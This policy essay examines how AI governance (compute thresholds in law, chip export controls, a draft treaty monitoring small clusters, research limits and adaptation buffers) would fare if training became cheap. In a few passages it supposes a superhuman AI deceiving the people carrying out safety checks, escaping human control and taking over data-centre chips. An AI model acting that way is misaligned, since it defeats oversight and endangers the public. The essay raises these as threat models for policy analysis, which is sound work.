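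Harm in the physical world usually takes many steps, and other people can block them. A supplier can refuse an order, a bank can question a payment, and a neighbour can call the police. If a plan has to pass five independent checks, and each check stops half the attempts that reach it, about 3% of attempts will succeed. Those checks would probably stop all of ten attempts, but about 300 of 10,000 would get through. The checks might also stop being independent if one superhuman system could work out how to deceive everyone carrying them out.

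Keeping superhuman AI in a few hands is also dangerous. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If only one government or company had superhuman AI, it might be able to replace them with systems trained to obey, and nobody outside would be strong enough to resist. Restricting access to prevent misuse could therefore enable much larger misuse by whoever controlled the restrictions.

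The atomic bomb is a warning about relying on the good intentions of a small group. Many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by saying Germany might get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany's defeat. Leo Szilard, one of the first to see that a bomb was possible, argued for demonstrating it over an unpopulated area, but the United States used it on cities. After the war, many of the scientists wanted international control, but by then, as Bostrom says, the decisions were no longer theirs to make.

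The later history of nuclear weapons also supports a middle position. Bostrom partly credits treaties and non-proliferation efforts with keeping the number of nuclear states to nine, and none of them has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A handful of superhuman systems, whose owners could check one another, might avoid both a single ruler and 10,000 chances of disaster. They could also lead to an arms race, as nuclear weapons did.

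### Facts that would settle the argument

The disagreement over wide access depends heavily on whether safe systems can contain a dangerous one. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of failure, and a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the total risk is 41%. If a single safe system is enough to prevent a catastrophe, all five must fail for one to happen, and the risk is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. Each additional developer therefore raises the risk in the first case and lowers it in the second.

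The answer probably differs from field to field. In software, researchers could track how often attackers exploit a serious flaw before most users have the fix. If that became rarer as both sides got better models, it would support wide access. In biology, a defence can take much longer to reach people, because vaccines have to go through trials and manufacturing. Repeating the 2025 laboratory trial with current models would show how much protection practical obstacles still provide once the advice is good. A completion rate still near 5% would suggest that these obstacles are strong, and a rate of 50% would mean they had mostly gone.

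The risk of losing control depends largely on whether a safety method can be copied as easily as the training method. If a few lines of code made any system built with the new algorithm safe, thousands of developers might be tolerable, except for any who deliberately removed the code. But even 50 developers could be too many if making each system safe took years of skilled work. Nobody can tell yet how hard it would be to make systems safe if they used an algorithm like the one Byrnes expects, because nobody has found it.

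The danger of concentration depends on whether outsiders can find out what the leading developers are doing with their strongest systems, and can stop them. If courts, legislatures and rival states could do both, restricting access would be much safer than if developers answered to nobody.

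## What governments and developers could do if training became cheap

Most laws on advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Developers can estimate how much computing they will use before they start, but nobody can test a model's dangerous abilities until it exists. The threshold also exempts small companies, which makes sense as long as dangerous models are expensive to train. If training became cheap, developers exempt from these laws could build the most dangerous models.

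### The thresholds in law

The European Union has two thresholds, and three US states share a higher one. The table draws on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, and on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Training compute (FLOP) | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, lower tier | 10²³ | Technical documentation, copyright policy |
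| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10²⁵ | Testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting incidents, cybersecurity |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | Publishing a safety plan, reporting on risks before release, reporting incidents |

The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois place their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California passed its law in September 2025. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois gives large developers another year before they must publish safety plans and pay for outside audits. These laws may not last, because a draft bill in the House of Representatives would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

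California's law counts any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law doesn't mention the computing used to train a teacher model, so a company that distilled a strong model could stay far below the threshold. An earlier version of New York's law covered distilled models, but legislators removed that part.

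The revenue test also misses well-funded developers with little revenue. Flapping Airplanes, for example, has no product, so it would probably escape the heaviest duties even if it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

### How a threshold goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and the compute needed falls *r*-fold each year. The time until *C* FLOP is enough is

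years = log(10²⁶ ÷ C) ÷ log r.

The table uses three published estimates of *r*, the highest of which is MIRI's figure for developers who are catching up.

| Fall in compute needed | Until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Until 10²³ FLOP is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold a year | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold a year | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60-fold a year | 7 months | 1.7 years |
| Thousandfold breakthrough | At once | At once |

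Once 10²³ FLOP was enough to train the model, renting the chips would cost about $220,000 instead of $220 million. The state laws wouldn't apply to the model, and in the EU its developer would normally need only the documentation and the copyright policy.

Lawmakers could lower the thresholds, but it isn't obvious that they should. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, points out that policy can have two targets. To track the most advanced developers, a government needs a threshold that rises as they buy more computing, but to control a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, it needs one that keeps falling, so a single threshold can't do both for long.

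A low threshold would also cover many harmless models. A US threshold of 10²³ operations, for example, would apply to Meta's small and now outdated Llama 3 8B, and to any other model trained with at least that much computing, however inefficiently.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a threshold that is right at one review will be ten times too high by the next.

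The EU's rules are more flexible, because its AI Office can place a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP in the upper tier if it considers the model dangerous enough. Californian lawmakers considered a weaker version of this power and dropped it, although the law they passed acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom had cited the same risk when he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The EU's power works only if somebody notices that a small model is dangerous, and developers in the lower tier don't have to test for that.

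### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, but Toner told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there has been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal. The controls can serve some goals better than others.

If the goal is to keep a rival country behind, chip controls help by delaying it. Suppose they leave the country with a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have, but it still learns about every new method. The delay is then one year if the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of ten each year, and about two years if it falls by a factor of three.

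Chip controls can prevent anyone from training a dangerous model only while training one takes thousands of chips. An H100 running fast, low-precision arithmetic at half its peak speed performs about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 13,000 of them for three months. If a breakthrough cut the compute needed a thousandfold, 13 would be enough, or about 50 at the slower speed that Denain and Wu assume. Customs officers have some chance of noticing 13,000 smuggled chips, but 13 would fit in two ordinary servers. Toner considers chip controls useless against somebody with eight chips in a basement, though she thinks they could limit the number of developers with world-class clusters.

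In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to models as well. CSIS reports that a 12 June directive blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. A rule like this can limit who uses an existing model, but it doesn't stop anyone from training another.

### Monitoring small clusters

MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty that would go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit.

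They chose 16 as the chip limit so that it would fit with the limits on training compute. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower training limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the higher one of 10²⁴. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore break the lower limit easily, but would need a long time to break the higher one.

The coalition would have to find the chips first. Data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find because of their size and power use, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians. Newly made chips would be easier to track, because only a few factories can make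 them.

Better algorithms would weaken this limit too. If 16 H100s are just below the danger level today and efficiency improves threefold a year, about five could do the same work after one year and fewer than two after two years. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, fewer than two would be enough after one year. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor them, and say it would be morally undesirable to try.

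A developer could already evade the treaty to train the system Byrnes expects. His figure of 2 × 10²² FLOP is above the treaty's lower limit, so the developer would need approval. But 16 H100s could finish the run in about two weeks, and their owner wouldn't have to declare them, so nobody would be in a position to enforce that rule.

A new learning method could also defeat one proposed way to check what declared chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so inspectors could allow inference but prevent training by connecting the chips with slow cables. If the missing idea turned out to be continual learning, a system would train while it worked, and this difference between training and inference might disappear.

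### Limits on algorithmic research

Because of this erosion, the draft treaty also restricts research. Article VIII covers methods that would greatly improve general AI or greatly reduce the computing it needs, ways of training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. An international body would classify each kind of restricted research as monitored or banned. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned kind. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal.

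Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative. If governments limited only computing power, better algorithms would keep making AI more capable. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Officials could interview these people and track where they work. Inspectors could also check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest somebody had done forbidden research.

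AI progress since 2025 has made counting researchers a weaker part of the plan. At that time, Scher and colleagues could write that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance the field much by themselves, but by late 2026 models were contributing key ideas to major mathematical proofs. A government would therefore have to monitor the work of AI systems as well as people, and Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring AI systems' work is harder and more invasive.

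The classifiers would also have to identify dangerous research. The treaty could be extended to brain-inspired AI if that approach seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, but Byrnes expects the crucial work to look obscure until shortly before it succeeds. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he calls regulating people who play with toy models and post their results online "a hell of an ask", and thinks it too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also complains that campaigns against AI concentrate on language models. This lets researchers trying to replace language models present themselves as the campaigners' allies, although he considers their work the most dangerous.

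The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996. Scher and colleagues list this as a precedent for controlling research, but Byrnes cites export restrictions on an encryption algorithm as a failure, because they didn't stop it from spreading and a court found them unconstitutional. Protesters printed the source code of one encryption method on T-shirts. A learning algorithm that fits in a few pages would be about as hard to contain.

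Nuclear secrecy is a more encouraging precedent. Since 1946, US law has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government sued a magazine to stop it from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The scarcity of uranium and plutonium also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and AI that was cheap to train would have no similar limit.

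Scientists can also restrain themselves. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. The agreement worked partly because the researchers could see what might go wrong. Many AI researchers don't think their work is dangerous, and Byrnes thinks those working on alternatives to language models are sincere when they say their work is good for safety.

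### Secrecy and security at laboratories

The people who discover a cheap method could decide not to publish it. This requires no new law or inspectors, but they would need to be well ahead, have excellent security and be willing to use their lead for careful testing. Byrnes thinks withholding the method could delay superintelligence by months at best.

Current rules do little to protect training methods. California requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, and the EU requires cybersecurity for models in its upper tier. Focusing on weights makes sense when they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. If training costs $44,000, the few pages explaining the method would be more useful to a thief than the weights.

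If the method leaks, Byrnes expects there to be no time left for safety work. But secrecy also has a serious drawback, because outside researchers can't study the new systems and the public can't prepare for them. Whistleblower protections help with this by letting an employee warn the government without telling the public. California and Illinois have such protections for the largest developers, but New York's legislators removed them from its law. Byrnes also thinks it would help slightly if governments confirmed that companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.

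### Limits on open release

A government could forbid developers to publish the weights of models above some level of ability, or make them delay publication. This would stop people from getting an expensive model for free. It would achieve much less if training were cheap, because anyone who knew the method could train a similar model. Keeping the weights private for a model that cost $44,000 to train would stop only people who had the hardware to run it but lacked the money or skill to train their own.

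A ban would also have to cover every country with capable developers. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would mostly change which country's models people download.

A short delay before capable models become openly available is easier to defend than a permanent restriction. Toner supports the present pattern, in which companies keep the newest models private and comparable open ones appear later, but she objects to trying to maintain the restriction indefinitely. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once capable models run on local hardware, governments can no longer detect misuse or enforce safeguards, so the methods they use to verify nuclear agreements won't be enough.

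### Objections from liberty and enforcement

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against strict controls. They think an intervention needs a stronger justification if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who make a tool rather than those who misuse it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on publishing algorithms would do at least the first two.

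Kapoor and Narayanan also expect controls to escalate. Restricting chip exports does little to contain an ability when open models are only months behind, so a government serious about containment would next have to require licenses for open models, and then perhaps require approval for research papers or limit where researchers can travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strict controls to say in advance where they would stop.

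Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Cheap training would therefore make controls both more intrusive and less effective.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse for liberty. They think that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. They would limit abuse of the treaty by defining its powers narrowly and having several countries oversee them. This is a good argument for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but a much weaker one for restricting models whose main danger is that they help criminals. It also wouldn't justify inspecting home computers,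 which Scher and colleagues themselves reject.

Governments would also have to want a treaty, and Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't yet exist. They suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner would accept that dangerous abilities will spread and have governments prepare before they do. She calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", when governments know what criminals will soon be able to do. Heim and Pilz have a similar plan for what they call the critical period. They want leading developers to warn governments early about new dangers, and they want governments to limit irresponsible groups' access to computing where defence would be especially hard.

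Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access or by improving their forecasts so that preparation begins sooner. If tests give four months' warning of a new ability, and open models match it five months after it appears, defenders have nine months to prepare. Forecasting also has the advantage of restricting nobody.

The US government has begun to collect this kind of warning. After Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, the White House considered making developers submit their most capable models for review before release, but the order it issued in June made submission voluntary. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has agreements to test new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CSIS. These agreements would provide little warning of a breakthrough at a start-up or a university.

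### What defenders could do in a few months

Recent open models have matched the hacking ability of the best closed ones after roughly four to seven months. Some of the measures Toner suggests could be completed in that time, but others would take far longer.

In computer security, developers could give trusted defenders early access to new models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and have them search the most widely used software for flaws first. Governments could pay for fixes to open-source programs that nobody is paid to maintain, and help hospitals and power companies install updates faster. Replacing old hospital equipment that can't receive updates would probably take years. Governments could also rehearse how to keep essential services running after a large attack.

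In biology, a government could stockpile protective equipment within months. It could also require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, although it would need other countries to do the same. A universal flu vaccine or a new broad-spectrum antiviral takes far longer to develop than any buffer measured so far, so that work has to start before anyone knows which model will make it necessary.

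If defenders get early access to a model, somebody has to choose them, and each extra organisation makes a leak more likely. It is also hard for a developer to delay a wider release when a rival is about to release something similar.

Toner doesn't claim this approach will always work. The buffer could be too short, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking. A thousandfold cut in training costs would be a similar shock because it could eliminate several years of expected warning at once.

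### General resilience

Some defences work whatever the source of the attack, and don't depend on knowing when an ability will spread. Screening DNA orders, for example, makes an attack harder for a trained biologist as well as for a novice with a chatbot. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues for much more effort on such defences, alongside attempts to limit what AI can do.

Kapoor and Narayanan take their evidence from the history of computer security. When the first internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, nobody tried to restrict access to computers. Companies improved their operating systems, paid people who reported flaws, and learned to distribute fixes faster. For years, automated tools have also been much better than people at finding some kinds of flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to their own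 systems.

Those tools needed skilled users, which limited how many attackers could benefit. An AI that plans and carries out a whole attack removes much of that limit, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Scher and colleagues add that defenders could win in the long run and still suffer terrible losses before they have secured everything. They also expect superintelligence to produce at least one weapon that nobody can defend against in time.

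Resilience is also hard to organise. It needs money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, schools, hospitals and companies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is one reason governments have done so little. The two researchers still prefer resilience because strict controls could fail all at once if a single breakthrough made models cheaper to train.

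### If the breakthrough comes without warning

Toner says that her argument doesn't apply to AI systems that escape human control, which is the danger Byrnes has in mind. He expects that tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence. If so, knowing where every giant data centre is and what code it is running would help governments only slightly. He considers ten H100s "all-but-impossible to track or govern". Rules that apply only when a company releases a product would come too late if, as he expects, superintelligence arrives before the release. He mainly recommends working out how to make such systems safe, and how to test them in isolation, before the new approach looks important.

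His pessimism depends on the first version being cheap to train. If it took about 10²⁷ FLOP, as his critic's argument implies, it would be above every compute threshold now in law, and a large company would probably build it. Governments would then have a year or more before training became cheap. They could use that time to inspect the system and decide whether to restrict the method, provided the company's reports reached officials who understood them.

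Even if training were cheap from the start, running many copies would still take a lot of chips. A group with ten H100s could rent more, but 10,000 of them at $2 an hour each would cost $480,000 a day. The group would also have to rent them from a cloud company, which could check who its largest customers are and what they are doing. The Californian bill that Newsom vetoed would have required operators of large clusters to identify such customers, but the law that replaced it does not.

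This control would work only if data centres were secure enough to stop a superhuman system from taking over their chips, which Byrnes expects it could do, and if the harm required many copies. Checking large customers might stop somebody from running 10,000 copies as hackers at once, but it wouldn't stop one person from asking one copy how to make a virus.
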